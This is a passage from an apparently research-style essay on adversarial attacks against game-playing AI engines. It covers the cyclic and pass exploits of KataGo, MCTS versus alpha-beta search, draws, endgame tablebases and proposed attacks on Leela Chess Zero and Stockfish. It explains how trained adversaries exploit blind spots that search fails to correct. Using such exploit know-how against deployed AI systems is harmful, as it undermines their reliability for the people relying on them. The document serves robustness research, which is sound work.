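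Researchers can measure an engine's mistakes exactly in games small enough for a computer to solve. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and checked every move against a perfect solver. All 60 self-play games contained errors, and on average the first error came within the first two moves. In 56 positions reached by random play, the agents found a best move in 33. The solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some of these errors may not have changed the result.

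Kong and colleagues also tested Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. The remaining squares always form a staircase, so a 9-by-10 board has only 92,378 positions, counting the empty board. The agents still matched the solver on only 61 percent of the moves in their games on this board, and on 47 percent on a 10-by-11 board. On square boards, where the winner can open diagonally next to the poisoned corner and then mirror the opponent, the agents played every winning turn perfectly in sample games. When Kong and colleagues added the solver's moves as an extra training target, the agents played all 60 test games on the 10-by-11 board without an error. The network could therefore represent the right strategy, but self-play had not taught it. These were modest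 agents, but their failure shows that self-play can leave gaps in an agent's play even when a game has few positions.

Part of the problem is that AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) tested a variant called Go-Exploit, which starts many games from other positions. In Connect Four, the two methods learned at a similar rate at first, but AlphaZero leveled off at a lower win rate against a tree-search opponent.

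Errors like these are not yet exploits, because a perfect solver punishes them by playing perfectly, while the Go adversaries win despite playing badly. *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022) also shows that a learned agent can come close to perfect results in Connect Four. With tree search added during play, the agent won nearly all the games in which it moved first, in a tournament that included a near-perfect alpha-beta program. This is almost the best possible result, since the first player can always win Connect Four with perfect play. However, none of the agent's opponents had trained to find its weaknesses.

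One participant in the online discussion of the KataGo attacks recalled a small 2018 project that had found a way to exploit an AlphaZero agent at Connect Four. The participant gave no details of the agent or the method. If the account is right, such an exploit can exist even on a board with 42 cells and at most seven moves per turn.

Shogi would help separate the remaining explanations. Like chess, it ends with the capture of a king, and its tactics are often short and forcing. But shogi players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so trades do not leave a losing player without attackers, and draws are rare. If an adversary trained with as much compute as the Go adversaries beat a strong shogi engine, trading down and draws would seem to be the main protection for chess engines. If it failed, the speed of attacks on the king would be the more likely explanation.

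## Monte Carlo tree search and alpha-beta search as defences

A wrong evaluation does little harm if the engine's search corrects it in time, so the third condition for an exploit is that the search fails to do so. KataGo and Leela Chess Zero use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), while Stockfish uses alpha-beta search. The two methods differ in which lines they examine and how they combine the results, so one may protect an engine better. If alpha-beta search does, that could explain why no comparable exploit of Stockfish is known, but not why none is known for Leela.

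### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

MCTS adds about one position to its tree per visit. Wang and colleagues describe a visit in engines like KataGo as having three steps.

1. The search starts at the current position and walks down the tree. With the engine to move, it follows the rule given earlier for the adversary's own turns and goes to the move with the highest sum of average value and exploration term. With the opponent to move, it subtracts the exploration term instead of adding it and takes the move with the lowest value, because all values are from the engine's point of view.

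2. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it and runs the network on it once. The network returns an estimated result and a prior for each possible next move.

3. The search includes the new estimate in the average of every position it passed through on the way down.

For a move $c$ in a position $x$, the exploration term is $\alpha\,\hat\pi(x)[c]\,\sqrt{S(x)-1}/(1+S(c))$. It is proportional to the move's prior, grows with the square root of the visits to $x$, and shrinks each time the search tries $c$. If the search keeps choosing other moves, the term for $c$ grows until the search tries it.

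A move the search has not tried has no average value yet, so KataGo and Leela Zero start it at the average value of the position it is played from, minus a penalty that depends on the total prior of the moves already tried.

After using all its visits, the engine picks a move $c$ at random with probability proportional to $S(c)^{1/\tau}$, where $S(c)$ is the move's visit count and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. If the only two moves have 600 and 400 visits, the engine plays the first 60 percent of the time at $\tau=1$ and 98 percent of the time at $\tau=0.1$. A move's average value affects this choice only by affecting how many visits the move received.

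### When the search first tries a refutation

Suppose the engine is considering a move that loses to one particular reply, the refutation. The network gives the refutation a prior of 0.0005 and prefers another reply, which looks better for the opponent by 0.2. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the search first tries the refutation when its exploration term exceeds the gap. If $N$ is the number of visits to the position so far, this happens when

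$$
1.5\times 0.0005\times\sqrt{N}>0.2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N>\left(\frac{0.2}{0.00075}\right)^2\approx 71{,}000 .
$$

With a prior of 0.05, the same calculation gives about 7 visits. The search therefore needs 10,000 times as many visits to reach the refutation when the prior is 100 times smaller.

The calculation leaves out the preferred reply's exploration term, which the untried move must also overcome. If the preferred reply has a prior of 0.9, the two figures become about 75,000 and 33. The gap of 0.2 is realistic for an untried move, because the penalty KataGo's rule subtracts can easily be that large once the search has tried all the likely replies.

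These visits have to reach the position where the refutation is possible. If only one in 50 does, the engine needs about 3.6 million visits in total before it tries the refutation once.

Trying the refutation once may not be enough. If the network also misjudges the resulting position, its estimate gives the search no reason to explore the move again. This happens when KataGo evaluates loop-shaped groups, whereas Leela's value network usually recognises winning moves to which its policy network gives a low probability.

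### How slowly an average changes

After the search finds a refutation, the new results still have to outweigh all the earlier, more optimistic visits. Suppose a move has had 1,000 visits with an average of 0.8, and the only alternative has had 100 visits with an average of 0.5. The search then finds a forced win for the opponent after the first move. Even if every further visit returns −1, the first move's average falls to 0.5 only after 200 more visits, since (800 − 200)/1,200 = 0.5. Ignoring exploration, the search then switches to the alternative, which needs another 1,100 visits to match the first move's 1,200. If time runs out before that, the engine will probably play the losing move.

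Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, derived the general rule for the opposite case, in which the search discovers a win. If a position has had $n$ visits with an average of $v$, and every new visit returns 1, the number of visits needed to raise the average to $t$ is

$$
n\,\frac{t-v}{1-t}.
$$

Raising an average from 0 to 0.7 after 1,000 visits takes about 2,300 more. The number of extra visits needed is proportional to the number already made, so a search that has been wrong for longer takes longer to recover. Replacing the average with the best value found reportedly tends to make the search brittle.

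They also measured the effect on artificial game trees 20 moves deep, using UCT, an early form of MCTS without priors. One of the two first moves won and the other lost, but the losing move looked better on a small sample because the outcomes after it averaged 0.5, compared with 0 after the winning move. When the winning line was short but the refutation of the losing move was many moves deep, UCT needed about 560 visits to settle on the winning move if its first few samples favored that move, and about 3,800 if they favored the losing one.

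A Go agent that DeepMind attacked in 2020 made a mistake of this kind in a position that Timbers and colleagues analyzed. The agent's network rated the position a certain win and gave passing a very low prior. Later in the search, the estimated value of passing fell from 1.0 to 0.23. The agent still passed, because it chose its move by visit count. Passing presumably gathered that many visits despite its low prior because it had a higher estimated value than the other moves for much of the search.

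An opponent who would win on points can refute a pass by passing in reply, so even a very short alpha-beta search would have found the problem. An MCTS engine can also reduce the risk by using move values as well as visit counts to choose its final move. KataGo does this by default, so it can choose a move with fewer visits if that move's value is clearly better.

Theoretical work shows how long the delay can get in the worst case. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a task in which a single player repeatedly chooses whether to stop or continue. With 10 steps, stopping at once earns a reward of 0.9, stopping one step later earns 0.8, and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end earns 1. Each step toward the best result looks like a mistake, as in a long sacrifice. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) extends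 the analysis to the search used in AlphaGo, AlphaZero and Leela Zero, and proves that with $D$ steps, the total reward lost can grow as fast as $2^{2^{D}}$, apart from a correction to $D$ of order $\log D$.

We can infer little about ordinary positions in Go or chess from this bound. It also doesn't apply to a search that never visits the same finished game twice, as Orseau and Munos note. As a related safeguard, Leela Chess Zero by default treats a checkmate it finds as certain and passes that result back up the tree where the rules of play allow, so a forced mate isn't lost through averaging.

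### How alpha-beta search chooses a move

Alpha-beta search is an efficient form of minimax. Minimax looks at every sequence of moves up to a certain length and evaluates the final positions. It then works backward, taking the highest value where the engine is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move. A move's score is therefore the value of the final position reached if both sides play the best moves according to the engine's evaluations.

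Suppose an engine playing White is considering moves A and B, with scores in pawns. Black's two replies to A lead to +0.3 and +0.5, so A is worth +0.3. The first reply to B leads to −1.0. B is therefore worth at most −1.0, which is worse than A, so the engine can skip Black's other replies to B. These cutoffs never change the result, and they save the most work when the engine searches the strongest moves first. With $b$ legal moves per turn and an even depth of $d$ plies, full minimax evaluates $b^d$ positions, while alpha-beta with ideal move ordering evaluates only $2b^{d/2}-1$. For eight plies of chess, with 35 moves per turn, that is about 3 million positions instead of 2 trillion.

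The engine doesn't know the best order in which to search moves in advance, so it uses iterative deepening. It searches one ply deep, then two, then three, and starts each new search with the moves that did best in the last one. It can also stop at any time and play the best move found so far.

A refutation takes effect much faster in alpha-beta search than in MCTS. If a move has scored +0.8 through ten rounds of deepening and the eleventh finds a reply that checkmates, the score immediately drops to a loss, no matter how many millions of positions supported the old score. The engine then looks for a better move.

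A search that stops at a fixed depth can misjudge a position in the middle of an exchange. Suppose the last move searched is White's queen taking a protected pawn. An evaluation at that point counts White as a pawn up, although Black can take the queen. Engines therefore extend such lines with a quiescence search, which follows captures, and sometimes checks, until the position is quiet. This catches unfinished exchanges, but not threats that begin with a quiet move. An engine can also play a pointless check that pushes an unavoidable loss beyond its search depth, a mistake called the horizon effect.

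Modern alpha-beta engines reach much greater depths by selective pruning, which gives up the guarantee that the result matches minimax. They search less promising moves to a smaller depth, and near the end of a line they skip quiet moves that seem unable to make up a large deficit. They also use null-move pruning, a shortcut that lets one side pass. MCTS similarly spends more visits on promising moves.

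### Short traps in chess and Go

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, proposed that short traps explain why sampling searches did well in Go but badly in chess. They define a trap as a position in which a player has just made a move that lets the opponent force a win, and its level as the number of plies the win takes. Légal's mate is a level-3 trap. A minimax search that goes one ply deeper than the trap's level always finds it.

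They took 200 grandmaster games and checked several positions from each for traps of up to level 5. About 12 percent of the positions after 47 plies contained one. In a second set of games, in which a third of the moves were random, the figure at that point was as high as 15 percent. They considered such abrupt losses unlikely in Go, where the winner depends on territory over the whole board, but they didn't measure this.

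They then let UCT explore as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap. UCT scores run from −1, a certain loss, to 1, and the correct score for the trap move is −1. The table gives the scores from four chess positions.

| Level of trap | Score of the move UCT considered best | Score of the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

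UCT barely distinguished the level-5 and level-7 traps from its best move. Starting the search inside the trap, so that every visit went through it, helped only with the level-3 trap. For the longer traps, the score stayed above −0.15 even when UCT searched ten times as many positions as minimax needed, although some runs found the level-7 trap after about five times as many. Nearly 70 percent of its visits in the level-5 trap, and nearly 95 percent in the level-7 trap, went to positions deeper than the trap itself, in long continuations that a correct reply would have ruled out.

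UCT's weakness in chess appears to be only partly due to its way of evaluating positions, which was to play random moves to the end of the game. In their 2012 paper, Ramanujan and colleagues replaced these random games with the evaluation function of GNU Chess, an older engine. UCT improved a great deal, but with 50,000 visits it was still only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same evaluation.

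The same paper also considers soft traps, in which the mistake costs a large advantage rather than the game. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, there was at least one position where a two-ply and an eight-ply search disagreed significantly about the best move's value. In one example, Black is in check and a two-ply search picks king to h8. White then pushes a pawn to f5 and traps a rook, and Black eventually loses at least a queen and a rook for White's queen. The eight-ply search finds the right move, pawn to g6.

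These experiments predate neural policy networks, and Leela's strength shows that sampling searches can play excellent chess. A good prior helps the search find a refutation sooner, but the search can still be slow to find refutations to which the policy network gives a low probability, and an adversary would look for those.

The cyclic attack is a problem for the other half of the theory, that Go has few short traps. KataGo's last mistake can come three plies before it loses a whole loop of stones, so Go can have soft traps at least as short as many in chess. These traps are rare in games between sensible players because neither side tries to surround a large loop. The adversary builds them on purpose, so their rarity does not protect KataGo.

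### How much search KataGo needs to avoid a trap

KataGo still loses most games to the original adversary at ten million visits per move, but win rates don't measure how well search corrects a particular mistake, because an engine that searches more might also build fewer loops. Wang and colleagues therefore took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. They gave KataGo more visits in these positions and checked whether it ranked a winning move first.

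| Visits | Positions solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

Search helps, and even a small amount stops the simplest attacks. A hand-written strategy of playing around the edge won 45 percent of its games against KataGo playing Black without search, but none of the hand-written strategies worked well once KataGo had 4 visits.

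However, the adversary can adapt. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the fully trained adversary while using a million visits per move. They gave KataGo a billion visits in each position, roughly a hundred times what engines typically use in tournaments, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

By a rough calculation, alpha-beta search could plausibly do better than MCTS against the shortest traps in Go. In six of the games that KataGo lost at 1,600 visits, the capture came only three plies after the last mistake, so a four-ply search from the position before the mistake would reach it. With 170 legal moves and ideal move ordering, this search takes about 58,000 evaluations, while KataGo's MCTS needed more than a million visits in one of the six positions. A poor move order would raise the number of evaluations to hundreds of millions.

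The advantage disappears against deeper traps. In games lost at ten million visits, the gap between mistake and capture averaged about eight plies. A nine-ply search with 170 moves per turn and ideal ordering takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> evaluations. At 3,000 per second, which is more than KataGo manages on high-end consumer hardware, that would take a year and a half. In chess, with 35 moves per turn, the same search takes about 54 million evaluations, which Stockfish can do in a tenth of a second on the most powerful hardware.

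Alpha-beta's protection against short traps thus depends on the game as well as the algorithm. Chess has few enough moves, and Stockfish evaluates positions quickly enough, that the engine can routinely check nearly all short traps. Selective pruning would reduce the computation in both searches but would also miss some traps, so these figures are useful only for comparing the two games.

### Where alpha-beta search fails

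Null-move pruning goes wrong in the zugzwang ending described earlier, with White's king on e6 and pawn on d6 and Black's king on e8, because White wins only if Black has to move.

Suppose an engine playing White already has a draw available and is considering a line that reaches this position with Black to move. The engine tests whether Black can hold by letting Black pass. White now has to move and can't win, so Black seems to draw even after wasting a turn. The engine concludes that the line offers no more than a draw and drops it, although it actually wins. An engine playing Black could enter the position in the mistaken belief that it was safe.

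Turning off null-move pruning in king-and-pawn endings avoids zugzwang errors there, and Stockfish also checks some null-move results with an ordinary search when it is searching deeply. Zugzwang can still cause errors when other pieces are on the board, but such positions are uncommon and hard for an attacker to bring about.

Reduced depth is a more general weakness. An engine searching 20 plies deep may search a quiet move near the end of its list to only 12. If the point of the move appears after 14 plies, the reduced search returns an ordinary score, and the engine repeats the search at full depth only when that score is surprisingly good. Placing a move late in the order therefore has much the same effect as giving it a low prior in MCTS. But as the engine deepens its main search, the reduced searches eventually lengthen too, so the mistake lasts only until they are deep enough to reveal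 the attacker's idea.

Alpha-beta is more sensitive than MCTS to isolated evaluation errors. If the engine rates one final position far too highly and the opponent appears to have nothing better, that position can determine the score of the whole line. MCTS would average the same error with thousands of other estimates. An attacker who knew of such positions could try to steer Stockfish toward them, but Stockfish would probably discover the error as the game approached the position and the search went beyond it.

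Neither kind of search helps much if the engine misjudges every position it can reach, as it may in a large fortress. Alpha-beta then picks one of the wrong evaluations, and MCTS averages them. Either search would need a better evaluation or a line long enough to reach a draw under the rules.

### Why the top Go engines don't use alpha-beta

No top Go engine uses alpha-beta search. In 2012, Ramanujan and colleagues wrote that minimax had not worked in Go because there are too many legal moves and nobody had a good way to evaluate a position. UCT dealt with both problems by concentrating on a few lines of play and evaluating positions with random games. The first program to play 9-by-9 Go at master level used UCT.

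Neural networks have since partly removed the second reason. KataGo's value network evaluates most Go positions extremely well, and an alpha-beta search could use it, but each evaluation takes a lot of computation. Alpha-beta depends on examining huge numbers of positions, which Stockfish can do because its small network needs only a slight update after each move. No comparably fast and accurate evaluation is in wide use for Go, where the status of a group can depend on stones far across the board.

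Quiescence search doesn't carry over easily from chess to Go. In chess, following captures usually settles an exchange within a few plies. A fight between Go groups may continue for dozens of moves before any capture, so there is no simple sign that a position is ready to be evaluated. MCTS suits the components of a Go engine better because the policy network narrows 250 legal moves to a handful, and averaging smooths out errors in the evaluation.

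These reasons explain why alpha-beta would make a Go engine weaker in ordinary games, but not whether it would also make one harder to exploit. Developers compete on playing strength, so they have had no reason to find out.

### Separating the search from the game

If the type of search explains the difference between Go and chess engines, MCTS engines should be vulnerable in both games and alpha-beta engines in neither. If the game explains it, engines for the same game should be about equally vulnerable whichever search they use.

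| | MCTS | Alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| Go | KataGo: adversaries win most games, even against deep search | No top engine exists |
| Chess | Leela Chess Zero: no published attack. DeepMind's 2020 agent: the attacker beat only an early copy | Stockfish: no published attack |

Only one cell contains a successful attack on a strong engine. The usual comparison of KataGo with Stockfish can't show which difference between them matters, because they differ in game, search, type of network and training method.

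An attack on Leela Chess Zero would be the most informative missing test, because the engine plays chess but shares MCTS and self-play training with KataGo. If an attacker with a curriculum and budget like those used against KataGo failed to beat it, the search type would be unlikely to explain KataGo's weakness, and something about chess would be a better explanation for the difference. The attack by Timbers and colleagues on a chess agent that used MCTS was too limited to settle the question.

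If the attack on Leela succeeded, chess itself would no longer seem to be sufficient protection, but it would still be unclear how much the search matters. Someone would also have to attack Stockfish with similar effort, and if Stockfish withstood the attack, the reason could be its speed or its evaluation rather than alpha-beta. A cleaner experiment would run both searches with the same evaluation, such as Leela's value network, and train an adversary against each version. The researchers could adjust the versions' thinking time until they played about equally well.

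A successful attack on Stockfish would be a stronger result in one respect, since it would show that alpha-beta search is not enough to protect an engine even in a game that suits it. A failed attack would be weaker evidence, because predicting Stockfish's moves takes a lot of compute and an attacker could run out even if the weakness exists.

Alpha-beta search in Go would be easier to investigate than it looks, because a first test doesn't need a strong engine. Researchers could connect an alpha-beta search to KataGo's value network and run it on the positions from Wang and colleagues' games, with the same number of evaluations as MCTS. By the rough calculation above, it should find more of the three-ply traps than MCTS does but miss many of the deeper ones. If it did much better than that, KataGo's search would be more responsible for its losses than the calculation suggests. If it did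 no better than MCTS even on the short traps, the network would be mainly responsible.

Shogi has strong engines that use Monte Carlo tree search and others that use alpha-beta search. Attacking one of each would be another way to compare the two methods within a single game, though the engines' networks and training would still differ.

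## Draws, the end of the game and endgame tablebases

The last condition for an exploit is that the engine's error decides the game. In Go, a komi that includes a half point rules out tied scores, so any mistake that puts the engine behind for good is enough. In chess, an engine that throws away a won position may still draw, and the attacker then needs another mistake to win.

### The same mistakes in two games

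Suppose an adversary plays so badly while preparing its traps that the engine is winning. It sets five traps per game, and the engine has the same chance of falling into each one. In Go, one success is enough. In chess, assume that each success gains the adversary one step, from lost to drawn or from drawn to won, and that it never gives a step back. It then needs two successes. If each trap works 20 percent of the time, the adversary's chances of winning are

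$$
\text{Go: } 1-0.8^5\approx 67\%,\qquad \text{chess: } 1-0.8^5-5\times 0.2\times 0.8^4\approx 26\% .
$$

| Chance that each trap works | Wins in Go | Wins in chess | Draws in chess | Losses in chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.4% | 9% | 90% |
| 20% | 67% | 26% | 41% | 33% |
| 50% | 97% | 81% | 16% | 3% |

Draws protect the engine most when its mistakes are rare. With traps that work 2 percent of the time, the adversary wins 25 times as often in Go as in chess. This difference matters early in training, when the adversary needs a few wins to start learning. Draws protect the engine much less against a reliable trap. The cyclic adversary beat KataGo in 97 percent of games at 4,096 visits per move. A chess trap that worked as consistently would still win most games if the attacker could set it twice.

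A blunder that allows a forced checkmate turns a won position directly into a lost one, as a blunder can in Go. Forced mates tend to be short, however, so the engine's search usually finds them in time. But according to Stockfish's FAQ, the engine discards so many moves that it misses some short mates until it searches quite deep. The errors that search is least likely to catch, such as misjudged fortresses, mostly turn a win into a draw.

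### How large an advantage has to be

Stockfish gives its evaluations in pawns, but they no longer correspond closely to material. The developers define an advantage of 1.0 as a 50 percent chance of beating an equally strong opponent. They last adjusted the scale on September 1, 2026, using about two million games between nearly equal versions of Stockfish. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a page on a site that tests development versions of the engine, reproduces the result. For an advantage of $x$, the chances of a win, a loss and a draw are approximately

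$$
W(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(1-x)/0.199}},\qquad L(x)=W(-x),\qquad D(x)=1-W(x)-L(x).
$$

| Advantage | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 92.4% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 92.5% | 7.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 2.0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | Under 0.1% |

In chess, a trap that takes the attacker from half a pawn behind to half a pawn ahead turns a 7.5 percent chance of losing into a 7.5 percent chance of winning, and the game usually ends in a draw either way. In Go, a half-point lead at the end of the game wins just as surely as a hundred-point lead.

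These figures come from fast games and apply when about three quarters of the material is still on the board. They also assume that the players are equally strong. An attacker that plays chess badly would need a much larger advantage, because it would still have to win the game against an engine that defends well.

The wide range of drawn positions could also help an attacker, who can give up half a pawn to prepare a trap and still not be losing. But holding such a position against Stockfish takes a very strong player, and the adversaries that beat KataGo are far weaker than that.

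Stockfish's FAQ says that top engines of similar strength draw nearly 100 percent of their games from balanced openings. Tournament organizers therefore choose openings that favor one side and have the engines play each one twice, swapping colors. This probably explains most of the fall in draws in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known engine tournament. According to the list of finals in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Stockfish drew 81 of 100 games in each of the two finals it won in 2019, 64 in spring 2023 and 36 in 2026, when it won 41 and lost 23.

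Even a clearly better opening often isn't enough to win. In *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025), Stockfish played 50,000 games against itself from openings rated between +0.90 and +1.19, and 45 percent were draws. Stockfish presumably had the worse side of the opening in most of its 23 losses in the 2026 final, so those losses are not a sign of a blind spot. For the same reason, an attack on a chess engine should start from balanced openings, or at least play both sides of each one.

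Attacking an engine trained on a chess variant with fewer draws would be one way to test how much draws matter. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), DeepMind researchers had AlphaZero play itself thousands of times under each of several altered sets of rules. They suspect that the variants are also draws with perfect play and that some are simply harder to play well. The board, most of the rules and the type of search would stay the same, so a higher win rate for the attacker would suggest that draws are an important part of chess engines' protection.

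### Attacks that only force draws

A player who regularly drew lost positions against Stockfish would have found an exploit too. In a tournament, the engine would lose half a point each time. If the player also lost to amateurs, the results would form much the same circle as in Go, because Stockfish beats amateurs practically every time.

Exploitability, however, wouldn't reflect this trick. If chess is a draw with perfect play, an opponent who always draws gains nothing over the game value, so the lower bound on the engine's exploitability stays at 0. The trick would count if the games started from a position that is theoretically won for White, where the game value is 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. An attacker who draws as Black then gains a full point, while an attacker playing White can gain nothing, since White should win anyway. Averaged over the two sides, the engine's exploitability is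 at least 0.5.

Something like a drawing exploit has happened by accident in top-level play. In the TCEC final that ended in January 2025, Leela won two games early in the match, and the games with colors reversed both ended in a fortress with a queen against a rook. According to *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), a blog post about the match, Stockfish for a while evaluated one of them as winning for itself. Leela presumably didn't plan this, but the game shows that such a misjudgement can survive a tournament-level search. An attacker would have to bring about the fortress on purpose.

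There also seems to be no known trained attacker that forces draws against a strong chess engine. Draws can explain why an attacker might fail to win, but not why nobody has published one that gets undeserved draws. One possible reason is that nobody has trained an attacker to do so.

### How the games end

The pass attack exploited the gap between human scoring and the Tromp-Taylor rules, as Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind had done in their 2020 attack on a Go agent. They guessed that the agent had seen similar losing positions only at the start of its training and had since forgotten that they lose. As both sides of self-play improve, they stop reaching positions where an odd scoring rule matters.

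Chess has no such disagreement about who won, but it has three drawing rules that an engine could mishandle.

Stalemate is the easiest draw for an engine to get right. The engine generates all legal moves and finds none, so its search only has to reach the position.

Repetition is harder to handle because it depends on earlier moves as well as the current position. To save time, engines store the result of each position they have searched and reuse it when a different order of moves leads to the same position. The stored result can be wrong if the position has already occurred twice in one of the lines, because a third occurrence allows a draw. Chess programmers call this the graph history interaction problem. Any search that shares results between move orders has to handle it, including Leela's newer search.

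The fifty-move rule depends on a counter, and the draw can be almost a hundred plies away. An engine that is a piece ahead but facing a fortress may therefore report a steady advantage until the counter has nearly run out.

All three of these rules lead to draws, so an attacker who exploited one would normally save only half a point. The attacker can win only if the engine damages its own position to avoid the draw, as Rybka did against Nakamura. In Go, misusing a scoring rule was enough to turn a lost game into a win.

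We can't learn much about such errors from tournament records, because organizers stop most games early. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) lists why games ended in one TCEC final. The tournament's draw rule, which stops a game once both engines have rated it nearly equal for several moves, ended 44 percent. Another 34 percent ended because the position was in a tablebase, and only 19 percent ended in checkmate.

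One failure from the next season's final comes fairly close. In game 43, Leela ran out of time after moving its pieces back and forth at length in a drawn position. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) attributes this to a probable bug in the engine's time management. Stockfish won both games of that pair as a result. An opponent who knew of the bug could perhaps have triggered it by dragging out drawn games. But it is an ordinary programming fault, which the developers can fix without retraining the network.

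### How tablebases are built

A program builds an endgame tablebase backward from finished games, as Lichess' *Op1*, an article from the free chess site of that name, explains.

To build the tablebase for king and rook against king, a program starts by marking every checkmate as lost for the player to move. In one of these, White's king is on g6, White's rook is on a8 and Black's king is on g8. The program then looks at positions one move earlier. If the rook is on a1 and it is White's turn, moving the rook to a8 gives checkmate, so the program marks this position as a win for White. In one position a move before that, Black's king is on h8 and it is Black's turn. Black's only legal move is king to g8, which leads to the position just marked as a win for White, so the program marks this one as lost for Black.

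A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. The program applies these two rules until it can't mark any more positions. The remaining positions are draws.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables first. Promotion keeps the number of pieces the same but removes a pawn. For each number of pieces, the program therefore solves the endings without pawns first, then those with one pawn, and so on.

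The fifty-move rule makes some otherwise winning endings draws, because the stronger side needs more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The widely used Syzygy tables account for this by storing the distance to the next capture or pawn move instead of the distance to checkmate. An engine that follows them doesn't reach the fifty-move limit in a position it can win in time.

### Coverage in 2026

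Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* announced the first free set, which Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man generated. There are about 4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> legal positions with seven pieces, and the tables take up about 17 terabytes.

With eight pieces, there are about 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> positions, some 90 times as many as with seven. Since 2025, Lichess has offered tables by Marc Bourzutschky that cover the eight-piece positions with at least one opposing pair, meaning a white pawn and a black pawn that face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote until there is a capture. Without a capture, the pair stays on the board and the position stays within the set. Any capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known result, so Bourzutschky could solve this set without first solving all the other eight-piece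 endings.

The partial set contains only 1.3 percent of the legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that occur in actual games. A game starts with eight pairs of opposing pawns, and at least one pair often survives until eight pieces are left. Lichess says that some nine-piece endings with two such pairs are also solved, and that full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon."

De Man has since written a program that could generate them on ordinary hardware. Posting as syzygy in the May 2026 forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, he reported completing two of the 2,520 tables needed. One of them, four knights against two rooks, took under six hours, but it is far smaller than many of the others. He didn't expect anyone to finish the full set before the end of 2030. He estimated that it would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes, roughly a hundred times as much as the seven-piece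 tables, so finding someone to store it may be the hardest part.

### What tablebases add to an engine

Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* describes two ways the engine uses the tables. If the position on the board has too many pieces for the tables, Stockfish looks up the positions with fewer pieces that its search reaches, so it can know that a line wins without calculating the rest. If the position on the board is in the tables, Stockfish keeps only the moves that preserve the best result and chooses among them by search. When Leela's search reaches a position in the same tables, it can use the stored result instead of its network's estimate.

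Endgame tablebases now add very little to Stockfish's measured strength. Uski, in *Stockfish github has nice syzygy test*, cites an experiment with a version from about 2018, in which six-piece tables added around 20 Elo points in very fast games and 10 in slower ones. By version 15, the gain was down to 2.7 points, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. In the 50,000 games that Uski reported in 2025, version 17.1 with tables won only 182 more games than it lost, a gain of 1.26 points with a margin of error of 1.46. In another test, at a longer time control, the gain was 1.77 points, give or take 1.53. Uski, in *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, says that this test used seven-piece tables, though another forum member says six. Newer versions of Stockfish evidently play endings so well that exact results from the tables rarely change the outcome.

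Tablebases make an engine only slightly stronger against an equal opponent, but they could still close off exploits that ordinary opponents never try, such as steering a lost game into an obscure ending that the engine misjudges. Similarly, KataGo's patch against early passing stopped the pass attack although it didn't make the engine stronger in ordinary games. Researchers could look for endings that an engine misjudges by running it without tablebases and checking its moves against the exact results, much as *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023) uses tablebases to compare the two engines.

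At least a third of games between top engines probably reach a tablebase position. In the TCEC final described above, 34 percent of games ended in one, and some of the games stopped by the draw rule would have reached one later. The final had only 100 games, so the true share could be about nine points higher or lower. The share may be quite different against a weak attacker, because the engine would often deliver checkmate while many pieces were still on the board, and the attacker would try to keep them there.

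The tables help little when an engine misjudges a middlegame position. In the locked-pawn position described earlier, neither side can force a capture, and four of the 11 pieces would have to come off the board before the seven-piece tables applied, so Stockfish's search finds no sensible line that reaches them. The search also can't reach the tables from an attack on the king with 20 pieces left, unless the forced line trades most of them. Tablebases therefore protect chess engines from some errors in simple endings, but they can't be the main reason no exploit of a strong chess engine is known.

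### Groups that are provably safe in Go

Full-size Go has no equivalent of a tablebase, because the number of stones usually grows during the game. The closest thing is an algorithm David Benson published in 1976 to identify pass-alive groups, which the opponent can never capture even if their owner passes on every turn.

To check Black's groups, the algorithm looks at the regions that Black's stones enclose, each a connected area without any black stones. A region is vital to a group if every empty point in it is a liberty of that group. The algorithm then repeats two steps until neither removes anything:

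1. Remove every black group that has fewer than two vital regions.
2. Remove every region that borders on a removed group.

The groups that remain are safe. White can't fill the last empty point of either vital region, because White's stones there would have no liberties while the group would still have one in the other region. A group with two one-point eyes passes the test immediately. So does the two-headed dragon, because both eyes are vital to each of its parts.

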